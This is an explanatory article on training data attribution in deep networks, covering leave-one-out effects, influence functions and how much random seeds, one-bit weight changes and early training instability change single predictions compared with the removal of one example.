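# Random seeds and the effect of removing one training example in deep networks

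## What is the effect of removing one example, and what is random in training?

Training data attribution is a family of machine learning techniques for finding which training examples a model's behaviour comes from. The basic question is how much the trained model's output on a particular input, called the query, would differ if one example had been missing from the training set. This difference is the example's leave-one-out effect. Researchers use it to find mislabelled data, explain a model's errors and trace an output to a copyrighted source. The survey *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) traces the idea to the statisticians Cook and Weisberg, who called it case deletion diagnostics.

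In deep neural networks, the effect of removing one training example is hard to measure because training is partly random. Two runs on the same data produce different models, and their outputs on the query often differ by more than removing one example would change them.

### A case with one answer

*Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples* (K and Søgaard, 2021) gives a small example with no randomness in training. A second-hand shop has four chairs, which weigh 3, 8.5, 9 and 9.5 kg and are 60, 85, 90 and 95 cm high. Least squares fits the straight line that predicts height from weight with the smallest total squared error. Its slope is about 5.1 cm per kilogram and its intercept is about 44 cm. Without the 3 kg chair, the other three lie exactly on a line with a slope of 10 cm per kilogram. The predicted height of a new 10 kg chair, the query, then rises from about 95 cm to 100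 cm, so the leave-one-out effect of the 3 kg chair on this query is about 5 cm.

The same chairs always give the same line, because the squared error, as a function of slope and intercept, is a bowl with a single lowest point. Every correct fitting procedure ends there, regardless of where it starts or the order in which it processes the chairs. The same is true of any model with a strongly convex training objective (a bowl of this kind in any number of dimensions), such as logistic regression with a penalty on large weights. With n examples, n + 1 fits give every leave-one-out effect exactly, so the four chairs require five fits.

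The loss of a deep network is not convex. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) point out in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* that when a network has more weights than training examples, many different settings of the weights reach the global minimum, and the one that training finds depends on the starting point and the path from there. If we remove an example and train again, the new model may differ from the old one because the example is gone or because training took a different path. K and Søgaard conclude that the leave-one-out effect makes sense as a gold standard only for convex problems.

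### What varies between two runs

To train a network, a program sets initial weights and then repeats one step many thousands of times. The step takes a small batch of examples, computes how the loss on that batch would change with each weight (the gradient), and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the loss. Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, list the sources of randomness in this process. The program draws the initial weights at random, for instance from a zero-mean Gaussian. It shuffles the examples before dividing them into batches, often again in every epoch (one full pass through the data). Augmentation randomly alters each image by cropping or flipping it. Dropout switches off randomly chosen units of the network at each step.

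The last source of randomness is the order in which a graphics processor finishes additions that it runs in parallel. Because of rounding, this order slightly affects the result. Libraries such as cuDNN, which carries out neural-network operations on Nvidia hardware, allow the order to vary because it is faster. In one test by Summers and Dinneen, this changed the output of a single operation by 0.003%. Users can turn the variation off, which reduces speed by about 15%, but they cannot reproduce the same variation in another run.

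The other sources of randomness can be repeated, because a computer generates its random numbers from a starting value, the seed, and the same seed gives the same sequence. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) uses separate seeds for initial weights, data order and augmentation, and reports that repeated runs produce the same network when all three are fixed. *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021) reports that predictions kept changing between runs on graphics processors even after the experimenters had fixed everything they could, and that the changes stopped only when they trained on a CPU. Presumably the two set-ups differed in their hardware and library settings. Researchers therefore need to check on each machine whether the same seed gives the same model.

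*Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) also counts the random split of the available data into training and test sets as a source of randomness. This suits a study of benchmark scores, but attribution measures the effect of the training set, so the training set has to be kept separate from the random part.

This suggests a notation. Let D be the training data and let s be the seed, a single value that stands for all the controllable randomness of a run. Then f(D, s) is the output on the query of the model that training produces from D and s. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, split this output into two parts:

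$$f(D, s) = F(D) + \varepsilon(D, s)$$

F(D) is the average output over all seeds, and ε(D, s) is the output with seed s minus that average, so ε averages zero over seeds. The standard deviation of ε, written σ below, is the noise between runs. For the chairs, ε is zero, so f and F are the same.

### Three quantities under one name

When the output depends on a seed, "the effect of removing example z" can mean several things. D∖z denotes the data without z.

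- The same-seed difference is f(D∖z, s) − f(D, s). It compares one run without the example to one run with it, and both runs use the same seed.
- The seed difference is f(D, s′) − f(D, s). The data stay the same and only the seed changes, so this has nothing to do with z.
- The expected leave-one-out effect is F(D∖z) − F(D), the average of the same-seed difference over all seeds.

As above, the change in loss is the loss after retraining without the example minus the loss with it, so a positive change means that the example was helping. Papers use different sign conventions, so the sign is worth checking before comparing numbers.

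K and Søgaard formally define the leave-one-out effect using the same random initialisation for both runs, so it is close to a same-seed difference. They ultimately recommend averaging over models that start from different initial weights and are trained on the data in different orders.

Even with the same seed, deleting z from the data file changes the data order as well as the data, because every later example moves up one place and all the following batches change. Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, avoid this by leaving z in place and setting its weight in the loss to zero. Wang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence*, define the effect of removing a single appearance of z. The two runs are identical up to the step whose batch contains z, where the second run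 leaves out the gradient of z. Both runs then use the same batches, starting from slightly different weights, and the effect is the difference in the query's loss at the last step. Under this definition, two copies of the same example have different effects if one appears early in training and the other late.

The claim that one example matters less than the seed now has two readings. One is about the average: the expected leave-one-out effect, call it δ, is smaller than the noise between runs σ. The other is about individual pairs of runs: a typical same-seed difference is smaller than a typical seed difference. How the two relate depends on how strongly the runs of a pair resemble each other. Let ρ be the correlation, over seeds, between f(D∖z, s) and f(D, s), and assume that removing z leaves σ unchanged. The seed difference then has mean zero and variance 2σ². The same-seed difference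 has mean δ and variance 2σ²(1 − ρ), because whatever the two runs share cancels when one subtracts them. The mean squares are

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\text{seed difference})^2\big] = 2\sigma^2, \qquad \mathbb{E}\big[(\text{same-seed difference})^2\big] = \delta^2 + 2\sigma^2(1-\rho)$$

A few made-up values show what can happen. "Typical size" is the square root of the mean square, in units of σ.

| δ | ρ | Typical same-seed difference | Typical seed difference | Expected effect below the noise? | Same-seed below seed difference? |
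|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 1.42 | 1.41 | yes | no |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.46 | 1.41 | yes | yes |
| 1.2 | 0.9 | 1.28 | 1.41 | no | yes |

The row with δ = 0.1 and ρ = 0 is the confusing one. If removing one example is enough to make the second run diverge from the first, sharing a seed no longer makes their results similar. The difference between them is then about as large as the difference between two runs with different seeds, and it is almost all noise. An experimenter who ran one such pair would see a large "effect of z", although the average effect is a tenth of σ.

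*Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025) trained a small fully connected network on UCI Concrete, a regression dataset, many times with different single examples removed. The output on a fixed query varied widely from run to run, and its distribution looked nearly the same whichever example was removed. The means differed slightly, but detecting this took a very large number of runs. The runs with and without the example used independent seeds, which does not bias the estimate of δ, because pairing seeds changes the spread of the differences but not their mean.

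Nguyen and colleagues use a slightly different criterion. They treat the leave-one-out effect τ as a random variable and say that noise dominates when its standard deviation exceeds its average absolute size, √Var(τ) > E|τ|. They compute the variance by comparing every model trained with z to every model trained without it, so most pairs do not share a seed. The average absolute size also contains noise, since a normally distributed τ with a true mean of zero still has E|τ| at about 0.8 of its standard deviation. In practice the criterion is closer to the reading about averages than to the one about pairs.

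### The influence function

All of these are attribution targets, meaning quantities that a method might estimate. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) calls separating the target from the approximation a major methodological lesson of recent work. The most widely discussed approximation is the influence function, which estimates a leave-one-out effect without retraining.

The influence function comes from robust statistics, which studies how much a few odd data points can distort an estimate. Bae and colleagues credit Hampel (1974) and Cook (1979). Koh and Liang (2017), who brought the method to modern machine learning in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, also cite Cook (1977) and a precursor by Jaeckel (1972). The early applications were small, and one paper by Cook and Weisberg had 24 data points and 10 parameters.

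The derivation starts from the trained weights θ̂, which minimise the average loss over the n training examples. Now give one example z a little extra weight ε in that average. The minimum shifts by some amount Δ. At the new minimum the gradient of the changed objective must be zero, and to first order this condition reads

$$H\,\Delta + \varepsilon\,\nabla_\theta L(z, \hat\theta) = 0$$

where L(z, θ̂) is the loss on z, ∇L is its gradient with respect to the weights, and H, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss, which describes how steeply the bowl curves in each direction. The solution is Δ = −ε H⁻¹∇L(z, θ̂). Removing z altogether amounts to ε = −1/n. Multiplying by the gradient of the query's loss turns the shift in weights into a change in that loss:

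$$L(q, \hat\theta_{-z}) - L(q, \hat\theta) \;\approx\; \frac{1}{n}\,\nabla_\theta L(q, \hat\theta)^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta L(z, \hat\theta)$$

Here q is the query and θ̂₋z are the weights after training without z. An example has a large influence when its gradient aligns with the query's gradient, especially in directions where the loss is nearly flat, because the other examples constrain the weights only weakly there.

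The formula is exact only for an infinitesimal change in the weight given to an example. It predicts that removing the 3 kg chair will raise the slope by 0.07, but the slope rises by 4.9. The fitted line passes within half a centimetre of this chair, so the chair's gradient is close to zero. H is also computed with the chair included, although most of the curvature disappears when the chair is removed. Removing one of only four examples, especially one so far from the others, is a large change, and the resulting error has nothing to do with seeds.

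The approximation is more accurate on larger datasets. Koh and Liang compared its predictions with actual retraining for a logistic regression on 55,000 images of handwritten digits. For a misclassified test image, they took the 500 training images with the largest predicted influence, removed each in turn and retrained. The predicted and actual changes in loss matched closely. They then tested a convolutional network with only 2,616 weights, kept small because they had to retrain it so often. It had not converged after 500,000 steps, and its loss curved downward in some directions, so they added a small constant, called damping, to the curvature to make H invertible. For the 100 most influential images, the correlation between predicted and actual changes was 0.86.

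Koh and Liang obtained that figure by retraining the network for 30,000 further steps from its already trained weights, so most of the randomness listed above could not affect the result. Bae and colleagues call this a warm start, as opposed to a cold start from new initial weights. The figure is often taken as evidence that influence functions work for neural networks, but it only covers the warm start. In Bae and colleagues' comparison, influence estimates agreed well with leave-one-out retraining for logistic regression and poorly for a multilayer network. Unrolled differentiation, a related method, follows the effect of an example through every step of a single run, so it need not assume that training has reached a minimum.

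### Loss, margin or predicted class

The output in these definitions does not have to be a loss. In the chair example it was a height in centimetres. Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products*, write the influence function for a general measurement of the query, such as the correct-class margin. For a two-class classifier, the margin m is the model's raw score in favour of the correct class. It is positive when the model is right, and the loss is log(1 + e^(−m)).

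The choice of measure changes how large an effect looks. In Koh and Liang's formula for logistic regression, the influence on the query's loss includes as a factor the probability that the model gives to the wrong label, which is close to zero for a confidently classified query. If a removal lowers the margin by 0.1 from 0, the loss rises by about 0.05. If it lowers the margin by 0.1 from 5, where the model is more than 99% sure, the loss rises by about 0.0007, roughly seventy times less. The predicted class changes only if the margin was within 0.1 of zero. Using the loss can therefore distort comparisons of effects across queries, but it does not distort the ranking of training examples by their effect on one query.

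As long as different seeds move the margin only slightly, the noise between runs shrinks by the same factor as the effect, and their ratio stays about the same. This need not hold when some seeds move the margin a long way. Suppose 99 runs out of 100 classify a query correctly with margin 5 and one run gets it wrong with margin −3. The average loss is then 0.037, and about four fifths of it comes from the single bad run. The average loss over seeds can thus depend mostly on whether the sample includes a few bad runs, while such runs barely change the average margin, which is 4.92 here.

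The predicted class is the coarsest of the three. One of the measures Summers and Dinneen use is disagreement between the predicted classes of two models, which they describe as the most limited and the most interpretable. In a single pair of runs, the predicted class either stays the same or changes. Averaging over seeds gives the proportion of runs that predict each class. If removing an example lowers the share of runs that predict "cat" from 62% to 61%, the removal has a real expected effect, but almost no individual pair of runs would reveal it.

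## How far apart do two runs on the same data end up, and why?

### Accuracy changes little

To measure the noise between runs, researchers train the same network on the same data many times, changing only the seed. Most of these studies use CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. The networks are mostly ResNets, convolutional networks in which each block of layers adds its output to its input.

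Picard (2021), in *torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need*, trained a 9-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 with 10,000 seeds, at 30 seconds per run. Test accuracy averaged 90.02%, with a standard deviation of 0.23 percentage points. The worst seed reached 89.01% and the best 90.83%, a gap that Picard says many computer vision researchers would accept as a real improvement. He also trained with 500 seeds for twice as long. Accuracy stopped rising after about 25 epochs, and the spread between seeds did not narrow any further.

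In a larger study, *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, Keller Jordan trained a similar network 60,000 times at each of four training lengths. One of these was zero epochs, where the network is untrained and its predictions are random.

| Training length (epochs) | Standard deviation of accuracy (points) | Gap between best and worst run (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.87 | 13.2 |
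| 4 | 0.56 | 6.6 |
| 16 | 0.19 | 1.7 |
| 64 | 0.15 | 1.4 |

The 64-epoch networks reached 94.42% on average. A standard deviation of 0.15 points is about 15 test images out of 10,000.

Jordan's results suggest that no seed is intrinsically better than another once networks are fully trained, whereas Picard concluded that some are. Jordan split the test set into two halves of 5,000 images and checked whether seeds that did well on one half also did well on the other. At 4 epochs they did. At 64 epochs, the quarter of runs with the highest accuracy on one half scored only 0.02 points above average on the other. Jordan estimates that on an unlimited test set, accuracy would vary between seeds with a standard deviation of only 0.033 points.

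### Single predictions change much more

Attribution concerns one query at a time, and the seed can greatly affect a network's prediction on a single input. Jordan reports that, of 60,000 fully trained networks, 36.2% classified CIFAR-10 test image 776 correctly and 60.7% classified image 796 correctly. The networks often disagreed on these two images even though they all had the same training data and nearly the same overall accuracy.

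The two facts are compatible because errors on different images are almost independent of each other. If a run gets image 776 right, it is no more likely than other runs to get image 796 right. Independence predicts that 21.97% of runs get both right, and the measured share was 21.83%. Let pᵢ be the share of runs that misclassify test image i, and let n be the number of test images. If errors are independent, then

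$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{accuracy}) = \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i(1-p_i)$$

For the 64-epoch networks this formula predicts a standard deviation of 0.145 points, and the measured one was 0.149.

We can use the same sum to estimate how many images one run gets right and the other gets wrong. For image i, the probability of this is 2pᵢ(1 − pᵢ). A standard deviation of 0.145 points on 10,000 images means that the pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) add up to about 210, so two runs differ in correctness on about 420 images, or 4.2% of the test set. Each run is right on roughly half of the 420, so most of the differences cancel out when we compare their accuracies.

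Disagreement between predicted classes, when measured directly, is this large or larger. Summers and Dinneen trained a 14-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 with 100 different seeds. Its accuracy was about 90%, with a standard deviation of 0.26 points, but two runs disagreed on 10.7% of the test images on average. For an 18-layer ResNet on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, the standard deviation was 0.10 points and the disagreement was 20.7%.

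If the runs are calibrated as a group, so that, for example, among images which 30% of runs call "cat", about 30% really are cats, then the average disagreement between two runs equals the average error rate. Jordan gives a short proof, which he credits to Jiang and colleagues (2021). The 14-layer ResNet fits this rule well, with an error of 10.0% and a disagreement of 10.7%. The ImageNet network fits it less well, with an error of 28.1% and a disagreement of 20.7%.

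The noise between runs is therefore very uneven across queries. Runs differ only in margin on an image they all classify correctly, but on an image like number 776, one run's prediction is little help in predicting the next run's. Jordan found that the noise also depends on the test data and on training choices. For an ImageNet network, the estimated standard deviation of true accuracy was 0.034 points on ordinary ImageNet photographs and 0.257 points on ImageNet-Sketch, which contains drawings of the same classes. When Jordan removed data augmentation, the variance of accuracy was 3.5 times as large as when he removed 80% of the training images, although both changes lowered average accuracy to about 87.5%. Switching off augmentation to simplify training may therefore increase the noise.

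### Changing one bit

To find which source of randomness causes the differences, Summers and Dinneen varied one source at a time, held the others constant, and trained 100 networks for each. The results were nearly the same whether the variation came from the initial weights, the data order, the augmentation or the tiny rounding differences of the graphics processor. For each source, the standard deviation of accuracy was between 0.22 and 0.25 percentage points, and the disagreement was between 10.5% and 10.7%. Varying all the sources at once gave almost the same figures (0.26 points and 10.7%).

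To explain why runs on the same data differ, researchers looked for the smallest change that would produce the same variation. They trained a network twice with identical settings, except that one weight in the first layer differed by a single bit, the smallest change the computer's number format allows. In one example, the weight changed from −0.0066514308 to −0.0066514313. After one epoch, the two networks' accuracies differed by 0.18 percentage points. The gap grew to 2.33 points after two epochs and 10.42 points after three, when one network was at 41.27% and the other at 30.85%. By the end of training the accuracies were close again, at 90.0% and 90.12%.

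Summers and Dinneen then repeated the one-bit change many times, each time in a different randomly chosen weight. Their results for several networks are below, next to the results of runs in which every source of randomness varied.

| Network and data | Accuracy SD, all sources vary | Accuracy SD, one bit differs | Disagreement, all sources vary | Disagreement, one bit differs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
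| 6-layer ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.43 | 0.41 | 20.1% | 19.8% |
| 14-layer ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 10.7% | 10.6% |
| 18-layer ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.18 | 0.13 | 4.8% | 4.7% |
| 18-layer ResNet, ImageNet | 0.10 | 0.09 | 20.7% | 20.6% |
| Small network, MNIST digits | 0.046 | 0.035 | 0.56% | 0.30% |

Except on MNIST, changing one bit produces almost as much disagreement between runs as using completely new seeds. In a small recurrent language model, two runs that differed by one bit disagreed on 17.7% of predictions, compared with 17.4% for runs in which every source of randomness varied. The sources of randomness have such similar effects because each changes the weights at least slightly, and training amplifies any slight change to about the same final size.

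Runs diverge this way only in networks with at least one hidden layer. In linear models, a one-bit change altered no test predictions, and the two runs stayed close throughout training. With a single fully connected hidden layer, accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.28 points.

Jordan repeated the experiment with a slightly larger change, multiplying one randomly chosen weight by 1.001. After 128 epochs of training, the average disagreement was 5.14%, compared with 5.19% for different seeds. In short runs, it was 7.0–7.5% for the changed weight and about 8.5% for different seeds. So two nearly identical runs need longer training to differ as much as runs with different seeds. Training length may also explain why earlier studies disagreed about which source of randomness matters most. *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* found that data order matters more than initial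 weights, and *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* found the opposite. In Jordan's one-epoch runs, varying a single source gave 25–40% less variation than varying all three. At 64 epochs, varying only the initial weights gave a standard deviation of 0.158 points, compared with 0.160 for varying all three.

### Why small differences grow

Take two runs that use the same batches, with weights θ and θ + d, where d is a tiny difference. A gradient step subtracts the gradient times the learning rate η. To first order, the gradients of the two runs differ by Hd, where H is the matrix of second derivatives from the influence function. After one step the difference between the runs is

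$$d_{\text{new}} \approx (I - \eta H)\,d$$

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves d as it is. In a direction where the loss has curvature h, the step multiplies the difference by 1 − ηh. If h is positive and ηh is below 2, the difference shrinks. If h is negative, meaning that the loss curves downward, the difference grows at every step. If ηh is above 2, each run overshoots the bottom of the valley by more than it was away from it, and the difference grows as well.

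A small difference between two runs can grow in a deep network because its loss has directions of negative curvature, especially early in training. A linear model's loss is bowl-shaped and has no such directions, so with a suitable learning rate the difference does not grow. If the difference grew by 10% per step, a made-up rate, a change of 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ in one weight would reach a size of 1 after about 225 steps. With batches of 512 images, as in Summers and Dinneen's runs, that is a little over two epochs.

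This argument only covers tiny differences between runs. Once two runs are far apart, their gradients and curvature differ, and the formula no longer describes how they separate.

### Spawning experiments and the loss barrier

In *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019) used a four-step experiment to determine when in training a network becomes committed to one outcome. Later authors call this experiment spawning.

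1. Initialise a network at random and train it for k steps.
2. Make two copies of the network.
3. Train both copies to the end, each with its own random data order and augmentation.
4. Compare the two finished networks.

The copies share only their initial weights when k = 0, and also the first part of training when k is larger. If the finished networks are similar from some k onwards, then the randomness after that point no longer determines where training ends up.

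The comparison in the last step uses the straight line between the two sets of weights. A point on this line is itself a network, because each of its weights is a weighted average of the corresponding weights in the two finished networks. One can therefore measure the loss at every point along the line. The loss barrier is the largest rise above the values that one gets by interpolating between the losses at the two ends:

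$$B(\theta_1, \theta_2) = \max_{0 \le \alpha \le 1}\big[\,L(\alpha\theta_1 + (1-\alpha)\theta_2) - \alpha L(\theta_1) - (1-\alpha)L(\theta_2)\,\big]$$

Here L is the loss over the dataset, usually the training data. Suppose two networks each have a loss of 0.13 on a ten-class problem, and the network halfway between them has the loss of an even guess among the classes, which is ln 10, or about 2.30. The barrier is then at least 2.17. If the barrier is zero, researchers usually say the two networks lie in the same basin, a connected region of low loss.

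Frankle and colleagues used classification error instead of loss and subtracted the mean error of the two ends. The two ways of subtracting give nearly the same number when the ends perform equally well. They evaluated 30 points along each line, averaged over nine pairs of runs, and treated a rise of less than 2 percentage points as no barrier. They called the barrier caused by different training noise *instability*. *Model Merging* (2026), a text on combining trained networks into one, still uses the loss barrier to describe this analysis.

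At k = 0, only a small network for handwritten digits had no barrier. For all the larger networks, the error halfway along the line rose to the level of random guessing, even though the two networks at its ends had started from the same weights and performed equally well. As k increased, the barrier shrank and then disappeared. On CIFAR-10, it was gone after 2,000 steps (3% of training) for a 20-layer ResNet and after 1.5% of training for VGG-16. On ImageNet, it took 20% of training for a 50-layer ResNet and 16% for Inception-v3.

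Copies made late also have less time to drift apart, which might have produced the same pattern. To check, Frankle and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 experiments, but trained each pair for a full-length run after copying and restarted the learning rate schedule. The barriers did not change.

*Deep learning versus kernel learning* (Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2020) used the same spawning design to study how the shape of the loss changes during training. It describes an early chaotic phase, after which a linear model built from the network's own gradients approximates the rest of training well. This fits the one-bit result for linear models, because small changes made late in training should grow much less if that part of training is close to linear.

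Two networks with no barrier between them can still make different predictions. Summers and Dinneen trained networks identically for a number of epochs and only then let one source of randomness vary. When the randomness began after epoch 50 of 500, the accuracy of the finished networks varied nearly as much as when it was there from the start, and starting it even later reduced the variation only gradually. Frankle and colleagues' 20-layer network became stable after 3% of training, which suggests that Summers and Dinneen's 14-layer network, despite its different settings, was also past the chaotic phase after 10%. If so, runs in the same basin can still disagree on many individual images. Attribution depends on individual images, so the early phase is only part of the explanation.

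### The butterfly effect

In spawning experiments, the two copies receive different data orders and augmentations for the rest of training, so it is unclear whether they separate because this noise keeps pushing them apart or because training amplifies the initial difference. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) tested this with a procedure called spawn-and-perturb, which removes the later noise.

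1. Start from a chosen set of weights, either random or from a pre-trained model.
2. Train up to a chosen time t.
3. Copy the network and add a small perturbation to the weights of one copy.
4. Train both copies to the end with exactly the same batches, augmentation and other randomness.
5. Measure how different the finished networks are.

In a control test, two copies trained without a perturbation ended up exactly identical, so any difference at the end comes from the perturbation. The experiments used two kinds. A batch perturbation points in the direction of the gradient on a randomly drawn batch, as if one copy had taken an extra training step. A Gaussian perturbation is random noise with the same distribution as the initial weights. A perturbation of size 1% is about 1% as long as the vector of initial weights.

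The main experiments trained a 20-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 for 25,000 steps with batches of 128. A batch perturbation with a relative length of only 0.01%, spread over all the weights at the start of training, reliably produced a large barrier by the end. Kwok and colleagues then perturbed smaller and smaller fractions of the weights, keeping the relative length the same. Changing a single weight was enough to create a barrier, and they note that this change is well below the noise from the graphics processor.

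When Kwok and colleagues applied the same perturbations only 0.5% of the way through training, the barriers were much smaller. That is 125 steps, or about a third of an epoch, and falls within the learning-rate warm-up, which lasted for the first 2% of training. Halfway through training, only perturbations of about 10% still caused any barrier. Earlier work had placed the end of the unstable phase after the first few epochs. Kwok and colleagues found that much of the gain in stability comes within the first few hundred steps, and that the network keeps becoming more stable after that.

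At the start of training, the direction of the perturbation made little difference, and both batch and Gaussian perturbations led to high barriers. Later, the networks tolerated Gaussian noise better than batch noise. The authors conclude that the early instability comes mainly from the state of the network rather than the particular perturbation.

Kwok and colleagues tested whether these barriers arise only because the two networks order their hidden units differently. Swapping two hidden units in a layer, together with all their connections, changes the weight vector but not the function the network computes, so two networks that learned the same function could still have a large barrier between them. They reordered the units of one network to match the other as closely as possible, but the barrier did not fall. Their matching method is approximate, so a better one might find an order that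 lowers the barrier. However, the same kind of method does lower the barriers between networks with unrelated initial weights, so its failure here suggests that the two networks compute different functions. The networks' internal representations of the same images also differed more after earlier and larger perturbations, which supports this conclusion.

A warm-up period ten times as long made training more stable, and so did a wider and shallower network. The wide network was the most stable of the single settings, and the paper suggests that its training is closer to that of a linear model. Combining the two helped more than either alone, but a perturbation at the start still led to a barrier. Training with Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight, was less stable than plain gradient descent. The paper contradicts itself on batch size and weight decay. The main text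 reports that larger batches increase stability and weight decay reduces it, while the appendix reports the reverse for both.

Kwok and colleagues measured the distance between the two copies' weights and the barrier throughout training. Neither grew exponentially, although the name suggests exponential growth, as in weather models, and the formula (I − ηH)d allows for it. They leave open what drives the separation. The distances depended very little on the size of the perturbation, so the plots show averages over all the sizes. Similarly, in the one-bit experiment, the smallest possible change led to nearly the same final noise as a new seed.

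The barrier results come from averages over three runs of a fairly small network, which had not fully converged.

### Starting from a pre-trained model

Many models used in practice are fine-tuned, meaning they start from pre-trained weights instead of random ones and train further on a smaller dataset. Two fine-tuning runs share their starting weights, except perhaps in a new final layer.

Kwok and colleagues found that fine-tuning was far more stable than training from scratch. They pre-trained a 50-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100, a dataset like CIFAR-10 but with 100 classes, and fine-tuned it on CIFAR-10. When they started from a late pre-training checkpoint, perturbations of up to 1% produced no measurable barrier, even at the very beginning of fine-tuning. The two copies stayed in the same basin, but their weights still moved apart, and the final distance barely depended on the size of the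 perturbation. It was 39.4 for a perturbation of 0.001% and 40.4 for one of 1%.

More pre-training sometimes led to larger barriers between fine-tuned runs. Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned MultiBERT, a set of language models, from checkpoints saved at 20,000, 200,000 and 2 million steps of pre-training. On two of the five tasks, QNLI and RTE, which both test inferences between sentences, the final checkpoint gave the largest barriers. They saw the same trend when they fine-tuned OLMo, an open language model with about a billion weights, on grade-school maths problems. Among vision transformers, which apply the architecture of language models to images, a model with an extra round of training on ImageNet had barriers about ten times as large as the same model without it. Kwok and colleagues speculate that long pre-training may overfit the model to its original data and make it brittle, but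 they did not test this, and they ran each fine-tuning experiment only twice. The distance between the final weights was closely related to the barrier in the small vision networks but did not predict it well in the BERT models.

Fine-tuning can be noisy even when it is stable, and a large model may be noisier than a small one. Picard fine-tuned three pre-trained networks on ImageNet with 50 seeds each. The standard deviation of accuracy was about 0.1 points, and the best and worst seeds differed by about 0.4 points. He had expected less variation because the runs shared all their initial weights except those of the last layer. Jordan fine-tuned two sizes of the language model BERT 1,000 times each on a small dataset for judging whether two sentences mean the same thing. The standard deviation of test accuracy was 0.80 points for the smaller model and 2.24 points for the larger one. For the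 larger model, most of this variation came from real differences in quality between runs, unlike in CIFAR-10 networks trained from scratch.

### How large a perturbation is one missing example?

A missing training example also changes the weights slightly, so one can compare it with the perturbations above. Each step uses the average gradient over the batch, so if one example is missing from a batch of size b and the other examples stay where they are, the step changes by

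$$\frac{\eta\,\lVert g\rVert}{b}$$

where ‖g‖ is the length of that example's gradient. Take a learning rate of 0.1, a batch of 128, a gradient of length 10 and a weight vector of length 100. These are illustrative numbers, chosen only for their rough size. The step then changes by 0.1 × 10 / 128, about 0.008, which is about 0.008% of the length of the weights.

Removing one example perturbs the weights by about 0.01%, a size at which Kwok and colleagues got a large barrier. They also got a barrier from their smallest perturbation, which changed a single weight by 0.01%. In a network with a million weights of similar size, a single weight is about a thousandth as long as the whole weight vector, so this change moves the vector by about 0.00001%. On these numbers, removing one example is a perturbation roughly 800 times larger.

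The comparison depends on when the example first appears, because the learning rate is low during warm-up. If the rate rises evenly to 0.1 over the first 500 steps, it is 0.02 at step 100, and the missing example changes that step by only about 0.0016% of the weights. In the first step the change is about 0.000016%, close to that of the single weight. An example appears once in every epoch of 391 steps, at a random position, so it has about a one in three chance of appearing in the first 125 steps, when the network is most sensitive. Otherwise, the two runs are identical until the example first appears, and by then training is more stable. If the change is large enough to matter only in the most sensitive period, then whether removing an example sends training to a different basin depends partly on where the data order places it.

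Repetition and momentum are reasons to expect a larger effect. Removing an example changes training in every later epoch too, because the example would have appeared about 64 times in a run of 25,000 steps. Momentum carries part of each step into later ones, and at a common setting of 0.9 it makes the total effect of one gradient about ten times as large. But an example's gradient usually shrinks once the network has learned to classify it correctly.

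Changing the data order perturbs training more than removing one example does. If the gradients of different examples were unrelated, the average gradients of two random batches of 128 would differ by about √(2/128) times the length of one gradient. This is 16 times the change from one missing example, and it happens at every step. However, the final distance between two runs hardly depends on the size of a perturbation made at the start of training. Removing one example may therefore separate two runs about as much as changing the seed does, in which case runs with and without the example would be only weakly correlated even if they shared a seed.

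Kwok and colleagues did not remove any training examples, so this remains an estimate. They also applied their perturbation only once, whereas a removed example is missing in every epoch. Jordan's replication of the one-bit experiment included a test that comes closer to a change in the data. Changing only the first batch caused about as much disagreement as changing one weight, and in long runs that was nearly as much as a new seed caused. But his batches had up to 500 images, so this was a much larger change than removing one example.

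In at least one case, changing the data did not separate the runs. As Frankle and colleagues describe, Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) trained simple networks from the same initial weights on two sets of handwritten digits that had no images in common. Test error was constant along the straight line between the finished networks. Handwritten digits were also the only setting in which Frankle and colleagues found no barrier, or rise in error along that line, when the data order differed from the start of training. The effect of removing an example on the final model may thus depend less on the example than on whether training is stable in that setting.

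## Is the effect of one example smaller than the noise between runs?

In the small networks where researchers first measured it, the effect of removing one example was usually smaller than the noise between runs. K and Søgaard tested whether an example's leave-one-out effect stayed the same when they repeated the whole experiment with a new seed. Nguyen and colleagues tested whether the effect's average over several seeds was distinguishable from the differences between models. Both groups mostly used training sets of 1,000 images or fewer, to limit the number of retraining runs. Small training sets should make the effects easier to see, since one image in 1,000 has fifty times as much weight in the loss as one image in 50,000.

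### Do the effects repeat with a new seed?

K and Søgaard used the handwritten digits 0 and 1 from MNIST, with 1,000 training images, and the handwritten letters A and B from CoMNIST, with about 800. Each set had 200 test images, and a simple convolutional network classified 95–100% of them correctly.

To test the effect of the initial weights, they used four random initialisations and kept the data order and all other settings fixed. For each initialisation, they trained on the full data, then removed each training image in turn and retrained from the same initial weights. This gives four lists of scores for each test image, one per initialisation, with one score for each training image. If the scores were reliable, the four lists would agree. They compared the lists in pairs and averaged the results over the six pairs and the 200 test images. They then did the same for four data orders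 and for different batch sizes.

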